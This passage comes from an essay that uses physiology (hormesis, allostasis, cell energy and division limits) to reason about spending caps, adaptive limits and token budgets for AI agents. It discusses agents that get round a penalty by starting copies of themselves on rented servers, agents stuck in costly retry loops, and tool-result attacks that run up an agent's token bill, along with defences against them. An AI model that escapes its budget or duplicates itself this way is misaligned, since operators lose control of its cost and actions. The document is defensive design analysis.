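|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.4 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 hours | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 80 minutes | 3.9 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 14.5 | −4.5 | −9 |

The best interval is about 80 minutes, which Henry calls the hormetic apex. Below about 41 minutes, which Henry calls the hormetic limit, each action does more harm than good.

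The same method can set a number of repetitions instead of a frequency. Henry imagines an office worker who has a use for five paperclips. If the value of each further clip falls steadily and reaches zero at five, the total value peaks at five clips, then drops back to zero by ten as the surplus grows. Both numbers rise if demand rises. Likewise, a person who eats one slice of pizza every two hours can enjoy more slices than one who eats the whole pizza at once.

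In Henry's algorithm, the agent keeps a database of actions with the size and duration of their effects. For each action it is considering, it estimates the effects from similar actions in the database. If it finds none, it asks a person. It then calculates the apex and the limit and chooses the action with the best combination of the two.

This gives a reason for a cooldown to last 80 minutes rather than 3 seconds. Most cooldown lengths have no such justification. But the database is hard to fill, because somebody has to measure how long an unwanted reminder annoys a customer, and the answer will differ between customers. Estimating an unfamiliar action from similar ones is also risky, because deleting a temporary file looks much like deleting a customer's file. And an action that is never useful has no healthy frequency. The accounting agent's attempts to repair a corrupted field were useless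 from the start, so the right number was zero, but the agent would have needed to know that they were failing.

### Acting without end to be certain

Critics of bounded goals object that an agent with a finite target may still never run out of work. Suppose an agent's only goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a box. It has counted 100, but there is a 1% chance that it miscounted by one, so its expected distance from the target is 0.01. A second count might reduce that to 0.001, and a third to 0.0001. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the agent would go on counting. It might also build walls around the box to guard against theft.

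A common answer is to penalize effort. If the penalty is 0.002 per count, the agent makes a second count, which reduces the expected distance by 0.009, but not a third, which would reduce it by only 0.0009. This works as long as the agent can't avoid the penalty. The critics point out that an agent could rent a server and start a copy of itself without the penalty. Starting the copy would take little effort, and the copy would then count and build forever on the agent's behalf.

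Pihlakas accepts that this could happen but disputes that making the copy would have no drawbacks for the first agent. That agent is still responsible for what its helper does, and if it has several goals, building walls endlessly will damage some of them. Walls are also only a means to an end, and each further metre should be worth less to the agent than the last. Pihlakas adds that someone who orders 100 paperclips presumably wants to take and use them, so the goal should end at delivery instead of requiring 100 clips in the box forever. Pihlakas considers bounded goals necessary but not sufficient for safety.

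These replies put most of the burden on the designer. An agent is accountable for what its helper does only if the designer includes the helper's actions in the agent's drive or budget. For software agents, that means counting every call by a sub-agent against the parent's budget.

A designer can also limit how certain the agent needs to be. If the agent is finished once it is 99% sure, it gains nothing from the second count or from starting a copy to perform it, so even a tiny penalty is enough to stop both. But an agent whose measurements are too poor to reach 99% would keep trying, so it also needs a cap on total effort. An agent that overestimates its own accuracy would stop too soon.

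### A set point held outside the model

A developer can keep the set point in ordinary code instead of relying on a model to track its own state. *Gubernaut* does this for a conversational agent's composure, using a controller that tracks the agent's "arousal" without reading any text.

For each incoming message, a second, smaller model supplies two numbers, an intensity I between 0 and 1 and a valence v between −1 (hostile) and +1 (friendly). The controller turns them into a measure of provocation and updates the arousal level:

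P = I × max(0, −v)

arousal ← arousal + gP − d

The controller keeps arousal within fixed limits. If the gain g and decay d, which are undisclosed, were 0.5 and 0.1, a hostile message with intensity 0.8 and valence −0.5 (P = 0.4) would raise arousal by 0.1. An equally intense apology with valence +0.5 (P = 0) would lower it by 0.1. When arousal is high, the controller instructs the model to respond to the evidence and ignore the hostility, and makes its word choice less random. A separate measure of repetition triggers an instruction to drop the current approach and look for a new one.

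The controller receives only numbers, so a hostile user can't talk it into changing its behaviour. A user can still try to persuade the model to ignore the instruction, and the smaller model may assign a friendly valence to threats made in a warm tone.

The first version lacked the valence term, so arousal rose when a user made an emotional apology. After the developer fixed this, arousal returned to normal but the model's replies stayed defensive, so the developer had to add a message telling the model that the tension was over. An outside controller can evidently reach its own set point without returning the model's behavior to normal.

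In the main test, four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3) answered 17 short prompts, most of them provocations, with and without the controller. The same four models then rated all the answers on a scale from 1 (calm) to 5 (highly reactive). The answers written with the controller were rated calmer in 15 of the 16 pairs of writer and judge, and the difference was statistically significant in 13.

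| Model | Average reduction in reactivity | Judges who found a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.48 | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61 | 4 of 4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.47 | 4 of 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |

GPT-5.5 had little room to improve in longer hostile conversations, scoring 1.26 without the controller and 1.12 with it on a scale that starts at 1. OpenAI's interface also did not accept the setting for randomness, so the controller could act only through instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse with the controller on one measure. When a user's flattery turned to contempt, its replies drifted further towards talking about itself than without the controller.

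It is less clear how much of the calm comes from regulation. The uncontrolled models had only a plain assistant prompt. A fixed instruction to stay calm might have achieved much of the same effect, and *Gubernaut* calls that comparison the most important experiment still to run. During development, a wiring fault kept the provocation measure at zero throughout a practice run, so the controller never intervened. The run still passed its tests, apparently because the agent's default instructions were calm and its word choice was less random.

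The fall in arousal after an apology is weaker evidence than the judges' scores, because the formula guarantees that fall whenever P is zero. The judges' scores show that the controlled replies stayed calm after the apology with all four models.

Software outside the model could enforce a set point by limiting an agent's tool calls, instead of relying on instructions. Suppose a shop's purchasing agent should keep 100 units of a product in stock. The software can count the units in stock and on order, and remove the purchasing tool whenever the total reaches 100. The model then can't order more, even if it reasons that it should or starts to drift after 40 sensible steps, as GPT-4o mini did.

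However, the software will enforce a wrong target just as firmly as a correct one. If the shop needs 300 units in December, someone or something has to change the target.

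## Allostasis and limits that move

Bodies constantly adjust their regulatory targets, often before demand changes, and physiologists call this allostasis. A shop does something similar when it raises its stock target from 100 units to 300 for December. The closest engineering equivalent is an adaptive limit, a ceiling on an agent's activity that software recalculates from recent behaviour or load. An adaptive limit can suit the work better than a fixed one, but it can also rise along with activity that is escalating out of control.

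### Blood pressure over a day

In the mid-1960s the neuroscientist Peter Sterling canvassed door to door in Black neighbourhoods of Cleveland and noticed that many of the people who answered had had strokes, which were rare in his own community. He and the biologist Joseph Eyer came to believe that social disruption raises blood pressure through the brain, and that homeostasis could not explain how. *Allostasis* (Sterling and Eyer, 1988) proposed a different principle, "stability through change". They defined it to mean that an organism stays stable by varying all its internal quantities to match the demands of its surroundings (quoted in Bechtel and Bich, 2024, *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*).

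Sterling's main example, in a chapter of *Allostasis, Homeostasis, and the Costs of Physiological Adaptation* (Schulkin, 2004), is a record of one healthy adult's blood pressure, taken every five minutes for 24 hours. Each reading gives the peak pressure as the heart pumps, followed by the lowest pressure between beats.

| What the person was doing | Blood pressure (mm Hg) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary daytime activity | About 110/70 |
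| Dozing in a lecture | 80/50 |
| Reacting to a jab with a pin | 150/70 |
| Having sex | 170/90 |
| Sleeping | About 70/40, with one hour as low as 55/30 |

Sterling argues that a regulator built to hold pressure at 110/70 would not produce this record. The pressure spends about as much time far below that level as above it. The changes also fit what the person is doing, whereas a badly tuned regulator would lag or swing back and forth. On this view, 110/70 is the most common reading only because it suits the most common level of demand.

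The record shows that the level moves, but it is weaker evidence of prediction, because the spike came after the pin and could have been a reaction to it. Meals are better evidence, since the sight, smell and taste of food trigger insulin release well before any sugar from the meal reaches the blood. Cannon himself reported that Harvard football players' blood sugar rose so much before a game that sugar spilled into their urine.

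Sterling's later paper, *Allostasis* (2012), argues that correcting errors by feedback is inherently inefficient because the error has to happen first. An animal that moves somewhere warm before it gets cold saves the energy it would have used to shiver.

### Whether allostasis adds anything to homeostasis

Sterling wants allostasis to replace homeostasis, but several physiologists reply that homeostasis never excluded the ideas behind allostasis. In *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*, Ramsay and Woods (2014) point out that Cannon described a range, not a fixed value, and that models of body temperature had adjustable set points by the 1960s. They cite Carpenter, who in 2004 dismissed allostasis as a vague set of ideas that homeostasis had always included.

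Sterling's criticism of Cannon is stronger on prediction, because Cannon never discussed whether organisms learn to anticipate a disturbance. But another researcher had already described "predictive homeostasis" in 1986. Bechtel and Bich trace the narrow version of homeostasis to Wiener and the other cyberneticists, who reduced it to negative feedback around a set point. Sterling is therefore criticizing a narrower idea than Cannon's, though one that many textbooks teach.

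Part of the disagreement is about the term "set point". To an engineer, a set point is a reference value that some component holds, like the temperature set on a thermostat. Many physiologists use the term as a metaphor for whatever level an animal defends. Sterling and Eyer originally wrote of readjusting the body's parameters "toward new setpoints" (quoted in *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis*), but by 2004 Sterling saw no sign of a set point in the blood pressure record.

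Ramsay and Woods prefer the term "balance point", which fits the rival account of body temperature that Imeri describes. If they are right, a lasting rise in blood pressure means that the balance among many independent responses has changed, not that the body has stored a new target.

Some researchers would reserve the word allostasis for cases in which the body's responses overshoot or work against each other. Armadillos in air at −5 °C shiver so hard that their body temperature can rise 3 °C above its usual level. In a later experiment, their temperature stayed high for all three hours in the cold. If an error in core temperature were driving the shivering, it should have faded once the animals were warm again.

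Such overreactions can harm the body. McEwen and Stellar introduced the term allostatic load in 1993, in *Stress and the individual. Mechanisms leading to disease*, for the harm that repeated or prolonged stress responses do to a person. Day (2005), in *Defining stress as a prelude to mapping its neurocircuitry*, asked whether homeostasis doesn't already include this harm. That seems a fair objection to the theory, but the term is still useful because it draws attention to damage that a steady reading can hide, as when blood sugar stays steady while the organs that regulate it wear out.

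In software, there is little argument about whether a set point exists, because an agent's limit is a number in a file. The practical question is who or what may change that number.

### Pressure sensors that get used to high pressure

Baroreceptors are nerve endings in the walls of the aorta and of the carotid arteries in the neck. They fire more as the artery stretches, and the brain responds by slowing the heart and relaxing blood vessels. This is ordinary negative feedback, except that the sensors adjust to the current blood pressure, which physiologists call resetting. According to *Linear and nonlinear identification of the carotid sinus baroreflex*, resetting can happen within 20 minutes at a new pressure. One possible cause is that tissue attached to the nerve endings slowly lengthens, so the endings sense less strain.

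Resetting is useful during exercise. *Cardiovascular Reflexes* describes how the reflex keeps its usual gain but operates around a higher blood pressure, so it doesn't counteract the rise that the muscles need. If the pressure stays high for months, however, the same adjustment makes the high level the new set point, as *Silent Effects of High Salt* explains for people who eat too much salt.

A simplified calculation shows how a reflex can come to defend the wrong level. Suppose the pressure rises from 100 to 120 and stays there, and the reflex's reference value closes half of the remaining gap each day. The error that drives the correction shrinks from 20 to 10, 5, 2.5 and then 1.25, although the pressure hasn't changed. By the fourth day the reference is almost 119, and the reflex would resist a return to 100 nearly as strongly as it first resisted the rise.

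Physiologists disagree about how much this matters for long-term blood pressure. Arthur Guyton and colleagues concluded that the reflex only buffers short-term changes and that the kidneys determine the long-term level. Experiments in animals support this view, since cutting the baroreceptors' nerves raises pressure for only a few days. *Arterial Baroreceptor Reflex Counteracts Long-Term Blood Pressure Increase in the Rat Model* argues that the reflex also has a long-term role.

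*A computational analysis of the long-term regulation of arterial pressure* also rejects the inference from resetting. In its model, stiffening of the aorta and carotid arteries is enough to cause high blood pressure with age, even with normal kidneys. A stiff artery stretches less at a given pressure, so the sensors register less than the true pressure. Sterling instead attributes high blood pressure to a brain that constantly expects to need it, and would treat patients by reducing the demands on them.

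These explanations call for different remedies, and so do their counterparts in an agent. If an agent spends too much because the limiter's reference has crept up, the remedy is to return it to its earlier value. If the software is miscounting the spending, lowering the limit only hides the fault. If the agent has too much to do, someone should give it less work.

### Relief that lowers the baseline

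Koob and Le Moal (2001), in *Drug Addiction, Dysregulation of Reward, and Allostasis*, start from the opponent-process theory that Henry also used and describe a target that moves in a more destructive way. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* adds that the unpleasant after-effect of drugs builds and fades slowly and grows with repeated exposure, so each dose can start from a lower mood than the last.

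If each dose lifts mood by 10 points but leaves the baseline 2 points lower, the sixth dose only returns the user to the mood they had before the first. The drug relieves a low mood that it caused, so the feedback is positive and use escalates. Koob and Le Moal think the lasting shift in baseline explains why people remain vulnerable to relapse long after they stop.

Teams can move an agent's cap in a similar way. *Agent Circuit Breakers*, a tianpan.co blog post for engineers, describes teams that set a step limit for an agent, see it fail a hard task at that limit, and double the limit. The next runaway agent can then run for twice as long. After five doublings, a limit of 20 steps has become 640. Each increase solves the immediate problem, which leaves teams less reason to find out why the agent needed so many steps.

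### A simulation with moving set points

Imran Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, tested whether moving targets help, using simulated animals that live in groups of six and need food and company. One kind has a fixed set point for energy of 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. The allostatic kind has a stress signal, loosely modelled on the hormone cortisol, which rises when the animal's needs go unmet and food is scarce. At each step, its set point changes by

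−2 × (change in stress) + 0.001 × (0.7 − set point)

A 0.05 rise in stress therefore lowers the set point from 0.7 to 0.6. Once stress is steady, the second term closes half of the remaining gap in about 700 steps. The program keeps the set point between 0.5 and 1.0.

A third kind, the social allostatic animals, also has a signal modelled on oxytocin. Friendly contact raises this signal, which makes the animal slower to enter a stressed state in which it may attack others.

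Khan ran each kind 24 times in each of three worlds, for 30,000 steps per run. The first world always had four items of food. In the second, the number fell gradually to one and rose again, and in the third it jumped between four and one every 2,000 steps.

| Comparison | Average gain in lifespan | Reported range |
|---|---|---|
| Allostatic over fixed | 13% | 0.3% to 26% |
| Social allostatic over allostatic | 19% | 7% to 31% |
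| Social allostatic over fixed | 29% | 18% to 40% |

The gains were larger where the food supply varied more. But the first comparison only just reached statistical significance, and Khan tested the fixed animals at a single set point. A fixed value of 0.5 might have done as well in lean times, and without that test it is hard to say how much moving the set point contributed. The animals also don't forecast anything, because their stress signal responds only to present conditions.

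The reported average stress threshold in the harshest world was 0.449, although the formula can't give a value below 0.5. Perhaps the average included dead animals as zeros.

The simulated animals can adjust their set point without penalty, which Khan acknowledges as a critical limitation. The simulation therefore leaves out allostatic load, which is what makes moving targets risky in real bodies. It does include two precautions worth copying. The target moves down when resources are short, and it has hard upper and lower bounds.

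### Limits that follow load

The best-known adaptive limit in computing also goes down under strain. Classic versions of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, use a method called additive increase/multiplicative decrease to share connections. Each sender raises its rate by a fixed amount while there is no sign of congestion and cuts it by a fixed fraction, usually half, when there is.

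Agents could share a service in the same way. For example, a service might handle 100 calls per minute for two agents that always use their full limits, which start at 80 and 10. Each limit rises by one every minute. Whenever the total goes over 100, the service reports an overload and both limits halve.

| | First agent's limit | Second agent's limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 10 | 70 |
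| After the first overload | 43 | 8 | 35 |
| After the second | 34 | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| After the third | 29.5 | 20.75 | 8.75 |

Adding the same amount to both limits leaves the gap between them unchanged, and halving both limits halves the gap, so the shares become more equal with every overload. No central controller has to count the agents. The method depends on prompt overload signals, because late ones make the limits swing more widely.

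This protects the service, but not the person paying for the agent. A large cloud provider may never run short of capacity, in which case the limit keeps rising. If the accounting agent had started with a limit of 10 calls per minute that rose by one every minute, it could have made about 2,400 calls in the first hour, at a cost of roughly $7,900. By then the limit would have been near 70 calls per minute and still rising.

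### Limits that follow the agent's own history

A limit can instead depend on what is normal for the agent. tianpan.co recommends measuring an agent's usual spending per minute and slowing the agent when its spending rises well above that. If a request normally costs ten cents, a run that spends five dollars a minute is suspicious even if it is within budget. Twenty calls in a minute from a customer chat agent is almost always a loop, but a batch job that is always busy needs a threshold set as a percentage above its baseline.

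The post also suggests comparing the mix of tools. If a typical run reads three files and makes one web search, a run that has read 200 files and searched for nothing is worth checking, though there may be a good reason for the difference. These are an engineer's recommendations without trial results, but adjusting a range to expected conditions is common in biology. Sterling notes that light varies about ten-billion-fold between day and night, while a visual sensor responds proportionally over only a tenfold range. The eye shifts that range to match the light it is likely to encounter.

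The trouble comes when the agent's use grows slowly enough to take the baseline with it. Consider a daily cap of 1.5 times the agent's average use over the previous seven days. If use grows by a fraction g each day, then

today's use ÷ seven-day average = 7g / (1 − (1 + g)⁻⁷)

The cap trips only if this ratio exceeds 1.5.

| Daily growth | Ratio | What the cap does | Use after 30 days if nothing stops it |
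|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.21 | Never trips | 4 times the original |
| 10% | 1.44 | Never trips | 17 times |
| 11% | 1.49 | Never trips | 23 times |
| 12% | 1.53 | Trips on the sixth day | 30 times |

An agent that starts at $10 a day and increases its spending by 10% a day is spending $174 a day after 30 days. Over that period it spends about $1,800, instead of the $300 it would have spent at a constant rate, without triggering an alarm. At 12% daily growth, the cap trips when use has roughly doubled. Steady growth trips the cap only above about 11.3% a day, regardless of whether the spending is useful.

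If the software only blocks the excess when the cap trips and lets the agent continue the next day, the capped spending still goes into the average and raises the next cap. A runaway agent that used its full allowance every day would reach 31 times its original spending after 30 days, even though the limiter blocked calls every day. Similarly, the reset reflex in the simplified example still works normally, but around the wrong pressure.

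### Stopping the drift

A fixed outer bound is the simplest safeguard. If the cap can never exceed three times the agent's original use, spending that grows 10% a day reaches the bound on day 12 and stops at about $30 a day instead of climbing to $174. The bound has to be based on what the owner can afford to lose, because one based on the agent's past use would drift too.

Another option is to let the cap fall quickly but rise slowly. With a maximum rise of 1% a day, the same growth trips the cap on day 5. Legitimate growth would also trip it, so a person would have to approve larger increases. If each approval request compares today only with yesterday, it will show a 10% rise and look harmless every time. The request should show the change since someone last examined the limit properly, and what the extra spending achieved.

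A baseline that the agent can't influence is better still. For example, a limit of 20 calls per customer order rises when orders increase, but not when the agent starts looping. It fails if the agent can create orders itself. Comparing an agent with others doing similar work would miss a faulty software update that raised spending for all of them at once.

Increases could also expire. The shop can raise its target to 300 in November, before the rush, and have the software return it to 100 in January. This is closer to what Sterling means by allostasis than a trailing average is, because the shop acts on a forecast and allows for the level to come down again. In the blood pressure record, the readings rise several times and fall afterwards, so a limit that has only ever gone up should be questioned.

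### Ashby's two levels

The British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby studied regulators that have to change themselves. He proposed a mechanism with two feedback loops, which he called ultrastability. A fast inner loop deals with everyday disturbances, and a slow outer loop acts only if the inner one keeps failing.

Wang and colleagues apply this to an agent's goals, which can fade as error messages and intermediate results pile up in a long run. Their inner loop repeats the original task to the model at intervals, keeps an explicit list of current goals, and triggers new planning if the agent begins to stray. If the agent keeps straying, the outer loop rewrites the goal, breaks it into different parts or asks a human. They warn that merging the two loops makes an agent either too rigid or liable to uncontrolled drift. This warning rests on argument, since theirs is a position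 paper. The seven-day cap is still a clear example of a design liable to drift, because it uses the same daily figures to enforce the limit and to revise it, with no separate check on whether a revision is justified.

Separating the loops doesn't settle what the outer one should do. Wang and colleagues treat repeated violations as a sign that the permitted region itself may be wrong. That could be reasonable for a goal, but it is dangerous for a spending cap, because a runaway agent also produces repeated violations. If the outer loop responded by raising the cap, it would let that agent spend more when it should be stopped. The outer loop needs other evidence before raising the cap, such as whether the agent is finishing more work. Without such evidence, asking a human is the safest of the three options.

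Ashby's own machine, the homeostat, changed its behavior and kept its limits fixed. He built it in the late 1940s with four connected units, each with a needle that had to stay within those limits. When a needle went out of range, an outer loop repeatedly switched the unit's settings at random until the needles settled. An agent built this way that kept hitting a cap would try a different plan or a cheaper model, and only a person could raise the cap.

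## Finite energy, limited cell division and action budgets

An action budget limits the total number of actions an agent may take on one task, however slowly it takes them. Cells have similar limits. They hold a small store of energy, which they constantly refill, and most human cells can divide only a limited number of times, a limit that does not reset.

### How a cell detects an energy shortage

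Cells run on ATP. Using a molecule of ATP turns it into ADP, which the cell recharges with energy from food. If recharging falls behind, an enzyme makes extra ATP from pairs of ADP molecules, and each pair also leaves behind a molecule of AMP. This reaction stays close to balance, so the three substances roughly follow a rule:

AMP/ATP ≈ (ADP/ATP)²

If the ratio of ADP to ATP doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the ratio of AMP to ATP quadruples from 0.01 to 0.04, which makes AMP a sensitive early sign of ATP shortage. AMP binds to and activates the enzyme AMPK, which speeds up processes that produce ATP, such as taking in glucose, and slows ones that use a lot of it, such as making protein and fat. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* notes that AMPK can also make the cell destroy itself under energy stress.

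A cell cuts its energy use well before its energy runs out, whereas a simple cap on an agent's budget does nothing until the budget is gone. Software could also cut back in stages. For example, it might block new sub-agents when half the budget remains, switch to a cheaper model at a quarter, and keep the last tenth for saving the work and reporting what is unfinished.

Energy limits an organism's total number of actions only in the short run. Food replenishes it, so over a longer period it works more like a token bucket, where actions can continue as long as the refills do. An AI agent with a steady supply of tokens could likewise run forever.

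### How a cell counts its divisions

In 1961 the biologists Leonard Hayflick and Paul Moorhead reported that normal human cells in a laboratory dish divide about 50 times and then stop permanently. Telomeres, the protective caps at the ends of chromosomes, set this limit, known as the Hayflick limit. The machinery that copies DNA cannot copy the end of a strand, so the caps shorten with each division. Once they are critically short, the cell permanently stops dividing or dies. Both daughter cells inherit the shortened caps, so the count of past divisions carries over to them.

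The enzyme telomerase can rebuild the caps on the ends of chromosomes. Stem cells use it, but most other cells make little or none. Roughly nine in ten cancers switch it back on and so escape the limit on cell division.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* compares telomeres to a counter of an agent's operations, and telomerase to a mechanism that resets the counter for trusted agents. Cancer is a good reason to be careful with resets. Every cell carries the gene for telomerase, so a mutated cell can use it to remove its own limit on division. To prevent an agent from doing the same, its counter should be stored where the agent cannot write to it.

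The Hayflick limit also does little to restrict the total number of cells. Fifty doublings turn one cell into about 10¹⁵, roughly 30 times the number in a human body. Sub-agents could multiply in the same way. If each agent can start two helpers, and each helper inherits a count one lower than its parent's, a starting count of 10 allows 2,047 agents.

The software can avoid this by dividing a budget among the helpers instead of copying it to each. Khan, who compiled the catalogue of budget overruns, built budgets that work this way. Splitting a budget produces two smaller ones that add up to the original, and the program can no longer use the original.

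### A bound on the number of steps

Bogdan Banu, who wrote *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, proves a simple bound on how long an agent can run. Suppose that it starts with a budget R, that every step costs at least c, and that nothing refills the budget. The software allows a step only if the remaining budget covers it. After N steps at most R − Nc remains, and this can't be negative, so

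N ≤ R / c

An agent with a budget of 200,000 tokens that uses at least 1,000 tokens per step can take at most 200 steps. This limit follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on biology. It guarantees that the run ends, but not that the agent finishes its work. Banu also states that the guarantee no longer holds if some steps use no tokens or if the budget can be replenished.

Whether a step uses up an agent's budget depends on what the software counts. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes a prompt in which only the agent's own output counts against its budget, not replies from the environment. Under that rule, an agent that writes a 20-token command and gets back a 50,000-token file would use only 20 tokens of its budget. With a budget of 200,000 tokens, it could do this 10,000 times, while its operator paid for the model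 to read every file. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Task budgets* describes a budget that includes tool results.

Even a complete count of tokens doesn't measure everything an agent uses. The DN42 agent needed very few tokens to rent machines that cost about $270 an hour. An agent with a token budget therefore needs separate limits on money, tool calls and time.

Requiring each step to cost more than zero doesn't limit the number of steps either. If the first step costs $1 and each later one costs half as much as the last, the total never reaches $2, and an agent with a $2 budget can continue forever. The bound therefore needs a fixed minimum per step. Tokens come in whole numbers, so a step that uses any tokens uses at least one, but a one-token minimum would still allow 200,000 steps on a 200,000-token budget.

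In *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes a budget that refilled automatically. Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, had set up a token wallet that charged his card $1,000 whenever it was empty. While at dinner, he checked his usage and found that his weekend coding session had cost $1,000. Jenkins was directing the work from his phone, but he blames much of the waste on the agent's mistakes. He has no limit on his usage, although his staff must ask for approval when they reach theirs.

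With k refills of size A, the bound becomes (R + kA)/c, so it holds only if a limit on k is enforced. For example, a wallet that starts the month with $1,000 and allows two $1,000 refills limits that month's spending to $3,000.

Jenkins later started using a tool that makes the assistant reply in short, blunt sentences, and he estimates that it cuts token use by 70%. A given job then uses fewer tokens, but the same token budget also allows more steps. If the minimum for each step falls from 1,000 tokens to 300, a budget of 200,000 tokens allows up to 666 steps instead of 200.

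Some software treats a retry as a new run with a new budget. Five retries then raise a 200-step limit to 1,200 steps, and unlimited retries remove it. Retry loops are the most common kind of runaway, so a budget that resets on retry fails to stop the runaways an operator is most likely to face.

### Reserving the cost before the call

Banu's bound assumes that the software can determine how much of the budget a step will use before allowing it. With a language model, the exact amount is available only after the answer arrives, so a limiter that adds up usage afterwards lets through one call that exceeds the budget.

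The alternative is to reserve the most a call could cost, refuse the call if the budget can't cover it, and return whatever the call didn't use. Khan compared his mechanism with a simple counter and a limiter called Agent Contracts. All three check the budget before each call, and none of them overspent. This was because they checked first, not because of the Rust language.

The difficulty is estimating the most a call could cost. Khan's default method estimates the maximum input from the request's length in bytes, then adds the maximum length of the answer. For Anthropic's models it doubles the input estimate, because the real count was up to 1.88 times the original estimate.

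Such caution ties up money, which matters mainly on prepaid accounts. The default method typically reserves four to six times what calls cost. Across 5,190 calls the average was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of calls must have had reservations far above their cost. Khan calculates that a company running 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would reserve $3,000 a day to spend $500. A method that adjusts its estimates from experience lowers the median to 2.1 times. Counting the tokens exactly before each call brings the median close to 1, but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds.

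Khan also tried reservation in Rig, an agent framework in production use, with 40 tasks and a cap of 5 cents. The software served 22 tasks, refused the other 18 and spent 4.04 cents. Each task cost about 0.18 cents, so the remaining 0.96 cents could have paid for five more. But the software reserved about 1.04 cents per task, 5.64 times the actual cost, which was more than the budget had left. Because unused reservations return to the budget, a single agent never leaves more than the amount of one reservation unspent this way. That amount was about a fifth of the 5-cent budget, but it would be negligible in a budget of $50.

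Reservation has a more serious gap with reasoning models, which write out hidden reasoning before they answer. According to Khan, providers bill for these hidden tokens, but the caller's limit on output length doesn't cap them, so a call can cost more than the software reserved. Early estimates for such models were wrong by as much as a factor of ten. Khan recommends relying on the provider's own controls on reasoning and using reservation as a backup. Many leading models now reason this way, so the gap affects a large share of agents.

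### Budgets that a retry cannot renew

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, combine reservation with a rule against resets. Their design protects agents from attackers who try to run up the bill through what the agent's tools return. It works in four stages:

1. Before the run, trusted software divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks. A subtask counts as complete only when the software has checked the result itself, for example in the order records. The agent's own report doesn't count.
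2. Each subtask gets a token budget once. The software estimates the need from earlier runs without attacks, takes the first request's maximum cost instead if that is higher, and adds 2%. Retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask brings no new budget.
3. Every call passes through a gateway that reserves its maximum cost, sends it, records the actual cost and checks the result before the agent sees it.
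4. If a subtask runs out of budget, gets stuck or hits a temporary fault, the software freezes it. The subtask can then draw on a recovery pool, which holds 10% of the run's total tokens. All subtasks share the pool and a limit of three recovery attempts, and nothing refills either.

A recovery attempt begins with a new conversation, which the software rebuilds from verified facts without the suspect content. The gateway also limits each run to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes, so even steps that use no tokens are limited.

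Chen and colleagues tested the design on 127 customer-service tasks, such as changing an airline booking. The comparison agent had the same subtasks but no budgets, gateway or recovery pool. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, the two agents did equally well without an attack. The table gives the results for the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens per task without the defence | With it | Change in tokens | Change in success rate |
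|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | +0.2% | None (76% for both) |
| Persistent context: up to four long messages that stay in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | −22.5% | −14 points (57% to 43%) |
| Oversized output: one tool result with 512 KiB of padding | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −76.9% | −3 points |
| Error loop: up to four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | −5.1% | +5 points (43% to 48%) |

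These percentages depend partly on how many tokens each attack added. The false timeouts added only about 39,000 tokens to the undefended agent's usage, so even a perfect defence could not have saved much. Of the tokens each attack added, the defence removed about 96% for oversized output, 65% for persistent context and 30% for error loops.

The error-loop test is also weak evidence about runaway agents. Its tools worked normally after at most four false timeouts per task, whereas LiteRAG's parser and the accounting agent's corrupted field would have kept causing errors. Budgets would probably help more with a permanent fault, but Chen and colleagues did not test one.

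Only the heaviest context attack clearly reduced success. The defended agent did as well as the other agent or slightly better with up to three injected messages, and did worse only with four. Perhaps the fourth message caused problems because the agent had already used its three recovery attempts. The token pool wasn't running short, since runs under this attack used only 39% of it on average. Whatever the cause, an attacker who can't drive up token use may still keep the agent from finishing its task.

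Token savings were similar with a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Under the largest oversized output, usage fell by about 74%, from 720,000 to 186,000 tokens. But the defended agent succeeded less often under the strongest error loop, so the five-point gain with Qwen may be due to chance.

Without the recovery pool, the design would have been much less useful. The next table, again using Qwen, averages over all strengths of each attack.

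| Attack | Success without recovery | Success with recovery | Share of the pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent context | 21% | 58% | 39% |
| Oversized output | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| Error loop | 31% | 55% | 32% |

A strict budget alone stopped the spending, but it also stopped most of the work. Adding a small reserve let many of the blocked tasks finish, and total spending stayed bounded because the reserve could not be refilled.

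The comparison leaves out simpler defences. Truncating long tool results might have stopped the oversized-output attack, where the design did best, and a single cap on the whole run would also have limited the bill. The design also requires subtasks that a developer can list in advance and check automatically. This is practical for changing a booking but would be hard for a request like "improve this codebase".

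### Whether agents spend better when they know what remains

*Bounded Autonomy* doesn't depend on agents managing their own budgets. A simpler approach is to show an agent its remaining budget and let it plan. Anthropic's task budgets do this with a running token countdown, which is advisory and meant to help the model set priorities and finish gracefully.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested a countdown of tool calls on agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. After each tool result, the software added a note with the calls used and the calls remaining. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers:

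| Countdown | Calls allowed per tool | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

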